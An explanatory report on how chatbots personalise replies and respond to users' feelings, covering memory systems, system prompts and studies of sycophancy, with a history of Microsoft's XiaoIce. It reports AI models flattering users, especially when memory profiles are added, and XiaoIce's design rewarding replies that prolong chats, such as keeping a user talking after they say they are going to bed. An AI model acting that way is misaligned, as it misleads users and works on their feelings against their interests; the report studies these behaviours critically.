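# Personalisation and emotional attunement in generative AI chatbots

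## What it means for a chatbot to fit its replies to a person and a mood

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in text or speech. The best-known ones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which are programs that have learned to produce text from vast amounts of writing. Their replies increasingly vary with the user and the user's mood. Personalisation means changing a chatbot's replies according to stored or inferred information about the user. Emotional attunement means fitting the content and tone of a reply to the feelings a user expresses. It does not imply that the system feels anything.

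Some companies sell chatbots mainly for friendship, romance or emotional company. Replika, launched in 2017, is one such companion app, and its users can specify whether their AI character is a friend or a romantic partner. In practice, people use companions and general assistants for overlapping purposes. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *She's Like a Person but Better*, surveyed 204 heavy users of Replika and ChatGPT, interviewed 30, and found people using Replika as a writing assistant and ChatGPT as an emotional confidant. Emotional resonance, personalised replies, constant availability and unfailing tolerance drew people to both products.

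### How a model produces a reply

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for each new token. The probabilities depend on the input text and on the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training. A company that wants gentler replies for unhappy users, or different replies for different users, therefore has to change the input or the parameters.

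Besides the user's latest message, the input normally includes the earlier messages of the conversation and a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company writes and most users never see. If the product has a memory feature, the software also adds notes about the user from past conversations. The model's parameters usually stay fixed while people chat, so a fact from last month can affect today's reply only if the software puts it back into the input.

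Anthropic publishes the core system prompts of its Claude apps, and they show how much of a chatbot's manner comes from plain written instructions. In *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, Anthropic tells the model to keep a warm tone while leaving room for disagreement, and not to encourage "highly negative self-talk or self-criticism". If users seem to be losing touch with reality, the model should validate their emotions but not their false beliefs. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) also rules out bullet points and other formatting in personal or emotional chats, because formatting makes a message sound formal.

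The published prompts are probably incomplete. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 about rules missing from its published prompt, and its answer described further blocks of text after the published part, including memory notes. A model's account of its own input is weak evidence, though it would explain where the missing rules came from. An automated summary that Willison posted of the changes from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 lists the removal of rules against thanking users for reaching out or inviting them to keep talking. The newer prompt does tell the model not to ask users to stay when they are ready to leave.

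OpenAI sets out what it wants from its models in a public document, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command for deciding which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. OpenAI also says it intends to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on site that doesn't benefit them. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values, including care, and added a subsection on how models should use conversations and memories to understand what people intend and prefer. This is evidence of what companies ask of their models, but how far the models comply has to be measured.

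In fine-tuning, a developer changes an existing model's parameters by training it further on chosen examples, such as several thousand conversations in which a discouraged person gets a patient answer. This training raises the probability that the model assigns to the answers in the examples. Afterwards, the model also tends to respond patiently to messages outside the training set, without any instruction in the input to do so.

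Training on feedback relies on judgements of replies instead of finished examples. In a common version, the model generates two or more replies to the same message and people mark the one they prefer. A separate model learns to predict those choices so that it can score far more replies in the raters' place, and the developer then adjusts the language model to produce more of what scores highly. The procedure doesn't distinguish between the raters' reasons for preferring a reply, so if they like being told they are right as well as getting accurate and considerate answers, the model will learn to do more of both.

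### One message, several replies

Suppose a user writes: "I failed my driving test again, I'm useless."

A generic reply might be: "Many people fail their driving test. Go through the examiner's feedback, practise your weak points and book a new date." The advice is sound and would suit anyone who has failed a test, but it doesn't address the user's "again" or "I'm useless".

A context-sensitive reply draws on the current conversation and situation. "Since this wasn't your first attempt, compare the feedback from each test and see whether the same fault turns up" is a better answer because it responds to the user's "again". It requires no knowledge of who the user is, so anyone who typed the same words could get the same reply.

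Now suppose the chatbot has stored notes from earlier conversations showing that the user failed on roundabouts in May and works night shifts. A personalised reply could be: "In May it was roundabouts. Ask your instructor for two lessons on the big ones, and book an afternoon slot this time, since you work nights." This is personalised because another user who sent the same message would get different advice. The reply is useful if the notes are still correct, but it is rather cold because it doesn't respond to how the user feels.

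An attuned reply might be: "I'm sorry, that's a miserable result to come home with after trying again. One failed drive has very little to do with your worth. Do you want to go over what went wrong, or leave it for tonight?" This acknowledges the disappointment and answers the self-condemnation without denying the failure, and it uses no stored facts.

A chatbot could instead reply, "You're not useless, you're obviously a brilliant driver! That examiner was unfair and you'll sail through next time." This also responds to the mood, and a user might well prefer it on a bad evening. But nothing in the user's message supports "brilliant driver" or "unfair", repeated failure is evidence against the first, and a user who believed the reply might rebook without practising. Agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice is called sycophancy. Agreement alone does not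 make a reply sycophantic, since users are often right, and a sycophantic reply can disagree with the user, as this one does when it contradicts "I'm useless".

A reply can be both personalised and attuned, for example if it mentions the roundabouts and is kind about them. Stored facts can also make flattery more convincing ("anyone who turns up after a week of night shifts deserves to pass") or serve manipulation, which works on a person's feelings or weaknesses instead of offering reasons. Attunement is easier to tell from sycophancy after a driving test, because the reply can be checked against the examiner's report. When a user asks whether leaving a partner was the right decision, a comforting answer may be impossible to check.

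### What empathy a text can display

Psychological theories describe empathy mainly through three capacities. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, list them as perspective taking (understanding another person's situation and feelings), experience sharing (feeling some of what they feel) and empathic concern (caring about them and wanting to help).

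Understanding is the part of empathy that a text can show most fully, because the reader can check it. If a reply links the user's distress to having tried again and failed again, the reader can compare that with the original message. A text can only report a shared feeling, and "I remember failing mine" would be false from a chatbot. Concern falls in between. A message can include its outward signs, which are advice, questions and offers of help, but wanting to help is a motive, and people show it mostly in what they do afterwards. Scholars disagree on whether empathy requires feeling. Many experiments avoid this dispute by measuring perceived empathy, which is how much understanding, care or support readers judge a reply to show, whatever produced it.

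Gueorguieva and colleagues defined ten "tactics" that annotators can identify in a text, such as paraphrasing, validating a feeling or giving advice, and marked them in replies to 101 Reddit posts by people seeking support. Three language models (GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, all since superseded) wrote 303 of the replies, and people with a background in psychology wrote 290. The models paraphrased the post in 97 to 100% of their replies, validated the writer's feelings in 90 to 96% and gave advice in 89 to 99%. None of their replies disclosed a personal experience, whereas 17.2% of the human replies did, as did 68.2% of a second sample, made up of well-rated comments by Reddit users. The models' replies therefore showed many signs of understanding but lacked the personal stories people often use to show that they share a feeling. Newer models may paraphrase less. In its November 2026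 prompt for Opus 5, Anthropic tells the model generally not to paraphrase users' messages, since this can come across as rude.

### From use to dependence

People confided in a program long before language models existed. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that searched each typed sentence for keywords and rephrased it by fixed rules, roughly as a psychotherapist might reflect a patient's words. Under the rules printed with the paper, the driving-test message would get the answer "YOUR DRIVING TEST AGAIN". The program replaces "my" with "your", repeats the words that follow, and discards everything after the comma, including "I'm useless". Yet Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched the work for a long time and knew that ELIZA was a machine, typed a few sentences to it and then asked Weizenbaum to leave the room. *Weizenbaum's secretary*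 (Berry and Ciston, 2024) reproduces Weizenbaum's 1967 and 1976 accounts of this, and cautions that later writers have confused the secretary with the "young lady" of the paper's sample dialogue. The anecdote comes only from Weizenbaum, who had meant to build a platform for research on conversation and not a chatbot, as *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) points out. Weizenbaum argued that the speaker supplies the missing understanding by assuming that the other party has knowledge and a purpose behind each stock phrase. The 1966 paper also proposes a version of ELIZA that would slowly build a model of the person conversing with it, which would now be called personalisation.

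A person can confide in a chatbot without needing it, so this report distinguishes use, reliance, attachment and emotional dependence. Use is sending messages to a chatbot, for any purpose and however often. Reliance is counting on it for something, such as an explanation of roundabouts or a calming word before a test, and can be sensible. Attachment is a felt bond with a chatbot, shown for example by sadness when conversations end. Emotional dependence is a persistent need for a chatbot's support that continues although it brings little benefit or does harm. Hours of use are a poor measure of dependence, because a learner driver who seeks reassurance every night, feels no better and loses sleep would fit this definition, while one who spends the same hours revising road signs would not.

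People can become attached to a chatbot without being mistaken about what it is. The heavy users Manoli and colleagues studied formed deep attachments while denying that chatbots had "real" human qualities, much as the secretary knew what ELIZA was. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* draws on research on close relationships to conclude that chatbots can respond in ways people experience as supportive, but make only superficial requests in return. Users therefore miss the benefits of negotiating with a partner and making sacrifices for them, and the chatbot may reinforce undesirable behaviour.

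### What surveys and trials can show

The survey by Manoli and colleagues covered people who used Replika or ChatGPT for more than three hours a week. The researchers recruited them through the survey platform Prolific and through social media, including groups for users of each chatbot, and asked about loneliness, depression and anxiety over the past week, among other things. Such data can describe users and show which traits occur together, but they are much weaker evidence about causes. If heavy users were lonelier than light users, the chatbot might have made them lonely, lonely people might have sought out the chatbot, or a recent move to a new city might have led to both. A single survey could produce the same results in all three cases. Researchers can adjust only for the other influences they measured.

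A randomised trial assigns people to conditions by chance, such as a chatbot with a friendly manner or one with a neutral manner. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, both in their loneliness and in ways that nobody measured. If they later differ by more than chance would readily produce, researchers can attribute the difference to the condition. This reasoning applies only to what was assigned by chance. If a trial assigns the chatbot but lets participants choose their hours, its heavy and light users may have differed from the start, as they may in a survey. A trial of a few weeks also cannot establish the effects of years of use, and the groups may cease to be alike if participants who dislike one of the chatbots drop out.

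Studies often report changes in a percentage, which writers can state in two ways. If the share of users who show signs of dependence rises from 4% to 6%, it has risen by two percentage points (6 minus 4), or by 50 per cent (2 divided by 4). The two figures are closer when the starting share is high. Gueorguieva and colleagues found advice in 96.0% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies and, with a different set of posts, in 55.2% of the later GPT-4o's replies, a fall of 40.8 percentage points or 42.5 per cent. A change in per cent means little without the starting share, because a rise of 50 per cent adds two people in every hundred if the share began at 4% and twenty if it began at 40%.

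## How ChatGPT and other assistants remember their users, and what memory does to their answers

ChatGPT remembers its users through several kinds of notes, which its software adds to the model's input. Users can write custom instructions about themselves and how they want it to answer. Saved memories are individual facts, such as a dietary preference, that the software stores apart from the chat where they came up. ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, files in the user's library and content from connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google's Gemini can use a person's web search history and Meta's assistant can use activity on Facebook and Instagram.

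OpenAI has changed how ChatGPT turns chats into notes. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the April 2024 version of saved memories wrote notes during the conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a July trip to Singapore. A year later the company added "dreaming", a background process that reads across many past chats and condenses them. The version launched in 2026 keeps a running summary and revises it as time passes, so a note about an upcoming trip becomes a note about a past one.

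The last step is to put the user's memories before their new message. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes this as p = [M ‖ q], where p is the prompt, M is the memories, for example as bullet points, and q is the new message. System prompts that outsiders have extracted suggest that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually insert a fixed set of memories at the start of each conversation. The memory notes that Claude listed when Willison asked about its prompt fit this account. OpenAI describes a more selective process, in which ChatGPT searches the history for relevant context only when that is likely to improve a reply.

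Assistants often select notes by comparing their topics with the topic of the new message. A separate model converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The software then computes the cosine similarity, q·h / (‖q‖‖h‖), where q and h are the embeddings of the message and of one stored note. The score is close to 1 when the embeddings point in nearly the same direction. The software passes the highest-scoring notes to the model. A high score means that a note is on the same subject as the message, but not that the note is true or that the answer should depend on it.

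### One profile and one changed answer

A memory profile is a condensed summary of facts and preferences about a user that the software places in the model's input. For the learner driver of the previous section it might read:

- Has failed the practical driving test twice. Roundabouts were the main fault in May.
- Works night shifts.
- Prefers short answers.
- Believes the local test centre fails people to meet a quota.

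Suppose the user now asks, "Should I take my next test at a different centre?" Without the profile, a sensible answer is that changing centres rarely helps unless the learner can practise on the roads around the new one. With the profile, the assistant could give a shorter and more useful answer: "Only if you can practise its roundabouts first. Book an afternoon slot." But the profile could also lead it to answer, "Yes, get away from that quota", which treats the user's suspicion as a fact. The assistant may have said, when the user first mentioned the quota, that it knew of no evidence for one, but the profile does not include that reply.

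OpenAI illustrates the benefit of memory with two answers to a question about flash equipment for underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general shopping list and leaves the user to check what fits. With memory, it names a trigger for the user's camera and housing, and warns that probably no single trigger will work fully with both of the user's flash models. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that OpenAI's scores for its memory system rose from 2025 to 2026, from 67.9% to 82.8% for recalling facts, from 55.3% to 71.3% for following preferences, and from 52.2% to 75.1% for staying current. These scores measure the correct use of memory, but they don't count cases in which a remembered fact should have made no difference. Better recall also does not necessarily bring users closer to a chatbot. In the four-week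 trial described later, memory barely changed how users felt about it.

A developer can also personalise a model by fine-tuning a copy on one user's writing or choices. This stores the user's preferences in the model's weights instead of as text, so the user cannot read or delete them, and the developer has to store a separate set of changes for each user. Training on a group's preferences costs less per user but works badly for people whose tastes differ from the group's. In *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals*, Kirk and colleagues (2024) describe the likely benefits and risks of tailored models for individuals and for society. The benefits include more useful answers, wider access and less dominance by one culture's norms. The risks include large-scale profiling, loss of privacy, reinforced bias and the exploitation of vulnerable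 people.

### Who decides what the software stores

ChatGPT creates most saved memories without being asked, although OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes them as details "you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". OpenAI's longer help page does mention that ChatGPT may save useful context by itself. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed data that 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, had obtained under European data protection law and then donated. Only 84 of the 2,050 memory entries, or 4%, followed a message with an explicit request such as "remember" or "note that". ChatGPT had created the other 96% unprompted. A search for trigger words can miss requests in other wording, but *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same share of unprompted updates, 95.36% of 7,051.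 Both analyses concern individual saved entries, and the newer background summaries depend even less on requests.

Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the entries and found personal data, as European law defines it, in 28%. About 7% contained data in the law's specially protected categories, most often about health, although OpenAI's policy is not to store sensitive information unless the user asks. These shares are rough because the model's labels matched human annotators' labels only 74% of the time on average. The labels were more reliable for psychological content, which appeared in 52% of entries and mostly concerned what users wanted or hoped for. One example recorded a fear of failure in major career decisions. Such notes can help an assistant give considerate advice, but they could also help someone tailor an argument to a person's weak points.

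Most entries closely matched what users had written. GPT-4o rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased and 14% as logical inferences, which left 9% with weak support or none. Some of that 9% may have come from uploaded files that the rating model could not see. Others were guesses, such as when ChatGPT noted that a user liked Nirvana after the user asked for similar bands.

Users can inspect and correct some of this. OpenAI provides a memory summary with a field for corrections, and a list of sources may appear under a personalised reply, though neither is necessarily complete. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a fact less often but does not delete it. Fully removing a saved memory requires deleting the memory, the chat it came from and any other copy, such as one in a file or connected app. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Turning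 memory off does not delete past chats, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns it back on. Temporary chats do not create or update memories, and users can choose to start one without existing memories. Parents can manage some of these settings on linked teenage accounts. New York's 2026 law limits what companies may do with what a child has confided.

Dash and colleagues propose intervening before the message is sent. They trained models to rewrite messages to reveal less, for example by turning "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. More than 94% of the rewritten messages prevented the software from attributing sensitive information to the user. But the general question also hides the user's personal struggle, so the chatbot can't respond to it with emotional attunement.

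### Two weeks of real conversations

Most tests of sycophancy put a single question to a model with no information about the user. Jain and colleagues instead recruited students at US colleges and asked them to use a study chatbot, running on GPT 4.1 Mini, for whatever they would normally ask an assistant. The 38 who finished averaged 90 queries each over about two weeks, each in one continuous conversation. The researchers then gave these conversations to five models and asked them for advice on ten everyday conflicts.

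The conflicts came from a Reddit forum, "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a dispute and strangers judge whether they behaved badly. In all ten, the forum had found the writer at fault. One writer had gone to a hotel during a 17-hour layover and left a friend, who had no visa, in the airport. The researchers removed identifying details so that any student might have asked the question, and counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o classified the replies, and its classifications matched those of the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample of 300.

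Each model answered under three conditions: without context, with a participant's full conversation, and with a memory profile of at most 20 sentences distilled from that conversation. The table gives the share of sycophantic replies without context and the estimated change, in percentage points, when each type of context was added.

| Model | No context | Change with conversation | Change with memory profile |
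|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a short profile raised the share of sycophantic replies from under a third to roughly three quarters, while the far longer conversation behind it had a much smaller effect. However, only the profile condition included an instruction to extract the user's key personality traits and use them in the reply, so some of the increase may come from that instruction and not from the facts in the profile. The researchers also had no access to the memory systems inside commercial products and built a simpler one. All five models have since been superseded. GPT 5.1's result suggests that a profile need not make a model more agreeable.

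Some of the increase had nothing to do with the user. When Jain and colleagues gave the models unrelated, machine-written conversations of the same length, sycophantic replies still rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini. For Gemini and GPT, these increases were close to those from real conversations.

A second test measured whether political explanations leaned towards the user's views. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a possible government policy on topics such as immigration and taxes, once with the participant's conversation in the input and once without. Participants saw both versions in random order and rated how closely each reflected their views, from 1 to 4. They also rated the model's attempt to describe their politics, from −2 for very inaccurate to +2 for very accurate, with 0 if the model declined to guess.

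In simplified form, the researchers estimated:

rating = baseline + β₁ × context + β₂ × context × understanding

Here context is 1 if the model had access to the conversation and 0 if not. The estimate of β₁, the effect of a conversation from which the model could infer nothing about the user's politics, was 0.18 for Claude and −0.04 for GPT 4.1 Mini, and neither differed reliably from zero. The estimates of β₂ were 0.20 for Claude and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini, and both differed reliably from zero. Ratings were therefore about 0.4 points higher for Claude and 0.24 points higher for GPT 4.1 Mini when the model described the user's politics very accurately than when it could infer nothing about them.

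The two tests plausibly differ because a model can slant an explanation towards a conservative only if something in the input indicates that the user is one, and two weeks of questions about statistics homework and recipes may not. A model doesn't need such information to side with someone who asks "Was I wrong?", because the question already suggests the answer the person wants. However, whether the models could infer a user's politics was not randomly assigned, and students who reveal their politics to a chatbot may differ from the rest in other ways that affect their ratings.

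### Advice, debate and pushback

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, assessed the warmth of replies separately from their substance. They gave nine models invented user personas, built from random traits such as age, education and personality, without telling the models how to use them. GPT-4o mini then compared each personalised reply with a generic one, and a score of 50% means no difference.

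On 250 requests for personal advice, personalised replies were more emotionally validating in 65.8% of pairs and more hedged in 70%, but more accepting of the user's framing of the problem in only 26.8%. The models often drew on the persona's traits to question that framing. On 250 posts from the Reddit forum that Jain and colleagues used, personalisation again softened the tone but did not change how the models assigned blame (50.3%).

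In debates, where each model had to defend a position, personalised replies were more open to the user's view in 70.4% of pairs. In a check on one model, Qwen3 235B, a few demographic facts were enough to produce the shift, while neutral text had no effect, which ruled out the length of the input as the cause. Kelley and Riedl then ran ten-round arguments between two copies of that model. The defender gave up its position significantly more often when rebuttals drew on the persona's supposed personal experience, but not when it was only told the opponent's persona.

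Their explanation is that personal details strengthen whatever role the model is playing. An adviser can use them to diagnose a problem, and a peer to find common ground. This fits the contrast between advice and debate, but it fits less well with another of their tests, in which the model had to keep a user's long-term goal in view while the user argued for an immediate preference, such as extreme workouts when the goal was to avoid injury. The model gave way more often when the arguments were personal, much as it had in the debates. This too is a kind of advice, so persistent pushback may matter as much as the role.

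Kelley and Riedl's results on the Reddit posts conflict with those of Jain and colleagues, who found that profiles made three of five models much more likely to clear the user of blame. A likely reason is that Jain and colleagues told the models to personalise, while Kelley and Riedl did not. Kelley and Riedl also used random personas, whereas Jain and colleagues built their profiles from real conversations, and the two teams tested different models and scored replies differently.

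### What extraction leaves out

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested how much sycophancy depends on the way memory software writes its notes. They work at Writer, a company that sells AI products to businesses, and examined three memory systems from other suppliers: Mem0, MemOS and Zep. For each of 598 questions with known answers in science, medicine and everyday morality, they simulated a conversation in which a user voiced a plausible misconception. A model then answered the question with no context, with the whole conversation, or with only the notes that a memory system had extracted from it. They measured sycophancy by taking the questions the model answered correctly without context and calculating how often its answer switched to the option the user's misconception favoured.

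GPT-5.2 switched on 5.7% of the moral questions when it had the whole conversation in its input. It switched on 41.2% with Mem0's notes, 34.3% with MemOS's and 18.1% with Zep's. The rates in science and medicine were far lower, at 1.1% with the conversation and 2.6% to 3.7% with notes. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate on the moral questions rose from 1.6% to 40.2% with Mem0.

The main problem was what the notes left out. Mem0 reduced a conversation on a moral question to 1.3 notes on average, typically recording the user's claim without the assistant's objection, as with the quota in the driving example. With Mem0, the rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the misconception (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% if the user had conceded the error. When a stored belief was correct, it turned most of the models' wrong answers on moral questions into right ones.

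Bensal and colleagues also tested the content of the notes separately from the instructions around them, which bears on the weakness in Jain and colleagues' design. Changing either one raised sycophancy on the moral questions, but changing the content raised it more. The sycophancy rate was 12.6% for the conversation with minimal instructions and 21.4% for the same conversation presented as "memories". Replacing the conversation with extracted notes raised the rate to 27.7% with minimal instructions and 31.2% when the notes were presented as memories.

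Several changes to Mem0 helped. A warning that memories might be opinions or misconceptions cut the rate on moral questions from 41% to 26.5%. Including the assistant's side of the conversation cut it to 20.3%, and replacing the notes with a short prose summary of both sides cut it to 12.8%. The summaries also scored slightly higher than Mem0's notes on a separate recall test (75.7% against 73.6%). But the team tested these changes only on Mem0, and its summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old. ChatGPT's newer memory also relies on summaries, though OpenAI has not disclosed whether they preserve the assistant's corrections.

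### Irrelevant details, fewer options and more agreement

A user profile can make an answer worse without making it sycophantic. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy and two other effects across 13 models. Irrelevant personalisation means bringing in personal facts that have no bearing on the question, such as a user's marital status in an arithmetic problem. Preference narrowing means leaving out options that would have been useful to the user. Each model answered with no user information, with a ten-attribute profile, with retrieved past conversations, and with both the profile and the conversations.

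With both, the average score for avoiding irrelevant details fell from 100% to 54%, the share of useful options that models mentioned fell from 81% to 40%, and the score for resisting sycophancy fell from 87% to 25%. The starting scores are somewhat inflated, because a model without a profile has no personal details to bring in. The drop in useful options is harder to dismiss. Personalisation is meant to narrow the options somewhat, but Wang and colleagues counted only options that would suit the particular user, and models omitted more than half of them. The omitted options varied with attributes such as the user's gender, age and physical health.

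Most of the problems came from the profile. Retrieved conversations alone hardly increased irrelevant details in most models, and adding them to a profile did not make the answers much worse. When the researchers reversed a stated preference in the profile, 94.8% of the replies on contested questions also reversed. Models differed widely when given both a profile and retrieved conversations, with GPT-5.4 mini scoring 96.5% on avoiding irrelevant details and Claude Haiku 4.5 scoring 15.6%. Wang and colleagues caution that such changes are not always harmful, since adapting to a user's mood may be welcome in a conversation about grief but out of place in one about arithmetic.

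### Would better selection solve the problem?

An obvious response to these findings is to have the software pass on only relevant memories, and it could certainly do this better. *OP-Bench* (2026) reports that memory systems retrieve even wholly irrelevant notes, and that models give more weight to the notes than to the user's question.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested this directly with a benchmark of 500 cases. In 200, a memory from one part of the user's life should not affect an answer about another. In another 200, a stored belief should not sway a factual answer, and in the last 100 the model needs a memory to answer well. They searched for cases that make models fail, and in the first two groups they counted a case as failed if any of three attempts went wrong. The median failure rates across 18 models, 53% for irrelevant memories and 97.8% for sycophancy, are therefore a poor guide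 to how often ordinary conversations go wrong. The changes in failure rates under different selection methods are more informative.

When the software passed on only memories with a cosine similarity above 60%, failures caused by irrelevant memories fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%. But failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%, so the assistant had effectively stopped using its memories. Using a language model to choose the memories had smaller effects. It reduced failures caused by irrelevant memories from 50% to 31%, raised failures to use helpful ones from 19% to 27%, and left sycophancy almost unchanged.

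The driving example suggests why. A good selector should drop the night shifts when the user asks what a road sign means. But it should keep the belief about quotas when the user asks about changing test centres, because the belief is relevant, so the fault is in how the model uses it. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they told models to consider whether each piece of personal information was necessary before answering. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant details rose from 15.6% to 91%. GPT-5.4 mini's score for resisting sycophancy rose only from 20.3% to 48%, compared with 99.5% when it had no personal information, and its coverage of useful options barely recovered. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) compared seven more elaborate memory systems and found that none reliably prevented sycophancy, though some made better use of memories that were appropriate to the question.

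Instructions about how to treat a memory seem more promising than selection alone. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated method to refine such instructions on five models. The refined instructions were to sort memories by relevance and never to treat a user's beliefs as established fact. They struck a better balance between avoiding errors and keeping useful personalisation than a blanket order to ignore memories. Bensal and colleagues propose changing the notes themselves, so that each records the user's claim separately from the assistant's reply. The learner's profile would record that the user suspects a quota and that the assistant knew of no evidence for one. Bensal and colleagues consider this the better long-term approach but have not yet tested it.

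## From XiaoIce to simulated users: building a chatbot to respond to feelings

Microsoft launched XiaoIce, a chatbot designed for people to befriend, in China ten years before ChatGPT gained saved memories. By July 2018, it had 660 million subscribed users in five countries. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes how Microsoft built it, in more detail than is usual for a commercial product.

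### Labels for the user and for the reply

The 2018 version of XiaoIce first rewrote each message so that it made sense on its own, for example by replacing "him" with the name of the singer under discussion. A set of classifiers then labelled the message with its topic, one of 11 intents (such as greeting or requesting), one of five emotions, and a positive, negative or neutral opinion of the topic. They also recorded how the emotion had changed during the conversation. If the software had a profile of the user, it added details such as age, gender, interests and occupation.

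A second set of labels described the reply that XiaoIce should give. Rules of thumb derived these labels from the user's labels and from XiaoIce's fixed persona. On the messaging service WeChat this was a reliable, affectionate and funny 18-year-old girl. Microsoft chose it after analysing millions of people's chats and finding that most of those who avoided abuse and inappropriate requests were young women. In simplified notation, the input to the rest of the system was

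s = (q, c, u, r)

where q is the rewritten message, c the conversation so far, u the labels for the user and r the labels for the reply.

In one example, a user asks whether XiaoIce really likes a singer called Ashin that much. The labels describe the user as a quiet 25-year-old salesman with no strong opinion of Ashin. His mood has moved from sad and nervous to neutral. The labels for the reply keep the topic but set the mood to happy and the opinion to positive. XiaoIce answers, "Why not? You don't like him?"

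To find such a reply, the software collected up to 400 candidates from a database of past conversations and up to 400 sentences from lectures and news reports. A neural network, given both sets of labels, wrote up to 20 more. A ranking model scored the candidates on how well they suited the message, the conversation and the labels for the reply, and the software picked at random from those that scored above a threshold. By 2018, 70% of XiaoIce's replies came from its own earlier conversations.

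The ranking model was trained on replies that people had graded from 0 to 2. A 0 meant the reply would probably end the conversation, and a 1 meant it would probably keep it going. A 2 meant the reply was empathetic, suited the persona and would drive the conversation forward. For a user who had failed an exam, "Don't worry, try it next time" got a 1 and "At least you don't have to wonder if you can pass" got a 2. For a user with stomach pain, asking whether they had drunk hot water got a 1, while "Come and talk to me, just distract yourself" got a 2. Because a 2 required a reply to both show empathy and prolong the chat, a kind reply that let the user leave could not get a high grade.

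### Conversation turns per session

Zhou and colleagues judged XiaoIce mainly by conversation turns per session, the average number of turns in a sitting. They could not use a success rate because a companion has no task to complete, and they considered the Turing test a poor guide to long-term engagement. They averaged over one to six months because a chatbot can prolong a single chat with evasions like "I don't understand, what do you mean?", but few users will come back. The average rose from 5 turns in 2014 to 23 in 2016 and stayed there through 2018. In their own user study, conversations between people averaged 9 turns.

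The measure rewards humour, variety and attention to a user's interests, all of which people may enjoy, but it also rewards making conversations harder to leave. One component changed the subject when a user's answers became bland, which added half a turn to the average session. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a user said "Okay, I am going to bed" and XiaoIce kept them talking by bringing up a song.

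The number of turns per session does not measure whether a conversation helped the user. A conversation that settles a worry in three turns scores lower than one in which the user frets for forty. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) mentions users who reported a more positive outlook and a sense of belonging, but satisfied users may be more likely to send such feedback. The longest recorded conversation lasted more than 29 hours. Zhou and colleagues recognised some of the danger, warning that users might become addicted to a personality no human could match. They set a 30-minute limit on sessions to protect users' health.

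Turns per session was not even a good measure of XiaoIce's empathy. It did not change significantly when Microsoft tested the module that produced the emotional labels. XiaoIce's active users on the social network Weibo grew from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months, and Zhou and colleagues count this as a success for the module. But they give no growth figure for a comparison group without it, so other causes may explain much of the rise.

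### Emotional cues inside a general model

Developers who use a large language model don't need to build a separate emotion classifier. *Empathy by Design* (2025), a review of mental health chatbots, explains that models learn emotional patterns from the text they first train on. Developers then strengthen some of these patterns by fine-tuning the models, sometimes on warmer wording, and by training them on feedback. This approach is more flexible than XiaoIce's set of five emotions, but it gives engineers no list of labels to inspect. The review also notes that current chatbots tend to offer only generic reassurance when a user needs more active help.

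Researchers can look for emotional information in a model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each successive layer of calculation. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) describes small classifiers, called probes, that identify a text's emotion from these numbers alone. The probes could still detect the emotion of a user's message hundreds of tokens into the model's reply. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) reports that emotions are easiest to tell apart in the middle-to-late layers, and that adding a suitable set of numbers to the activations there changes the type and strength of emotion in the reply.

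The most detailed study comes from Anthropic. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, with 1,200 stories per emotion. For each emotion they computed

emotion vector = average activations for that emotion − average activations across all emotions

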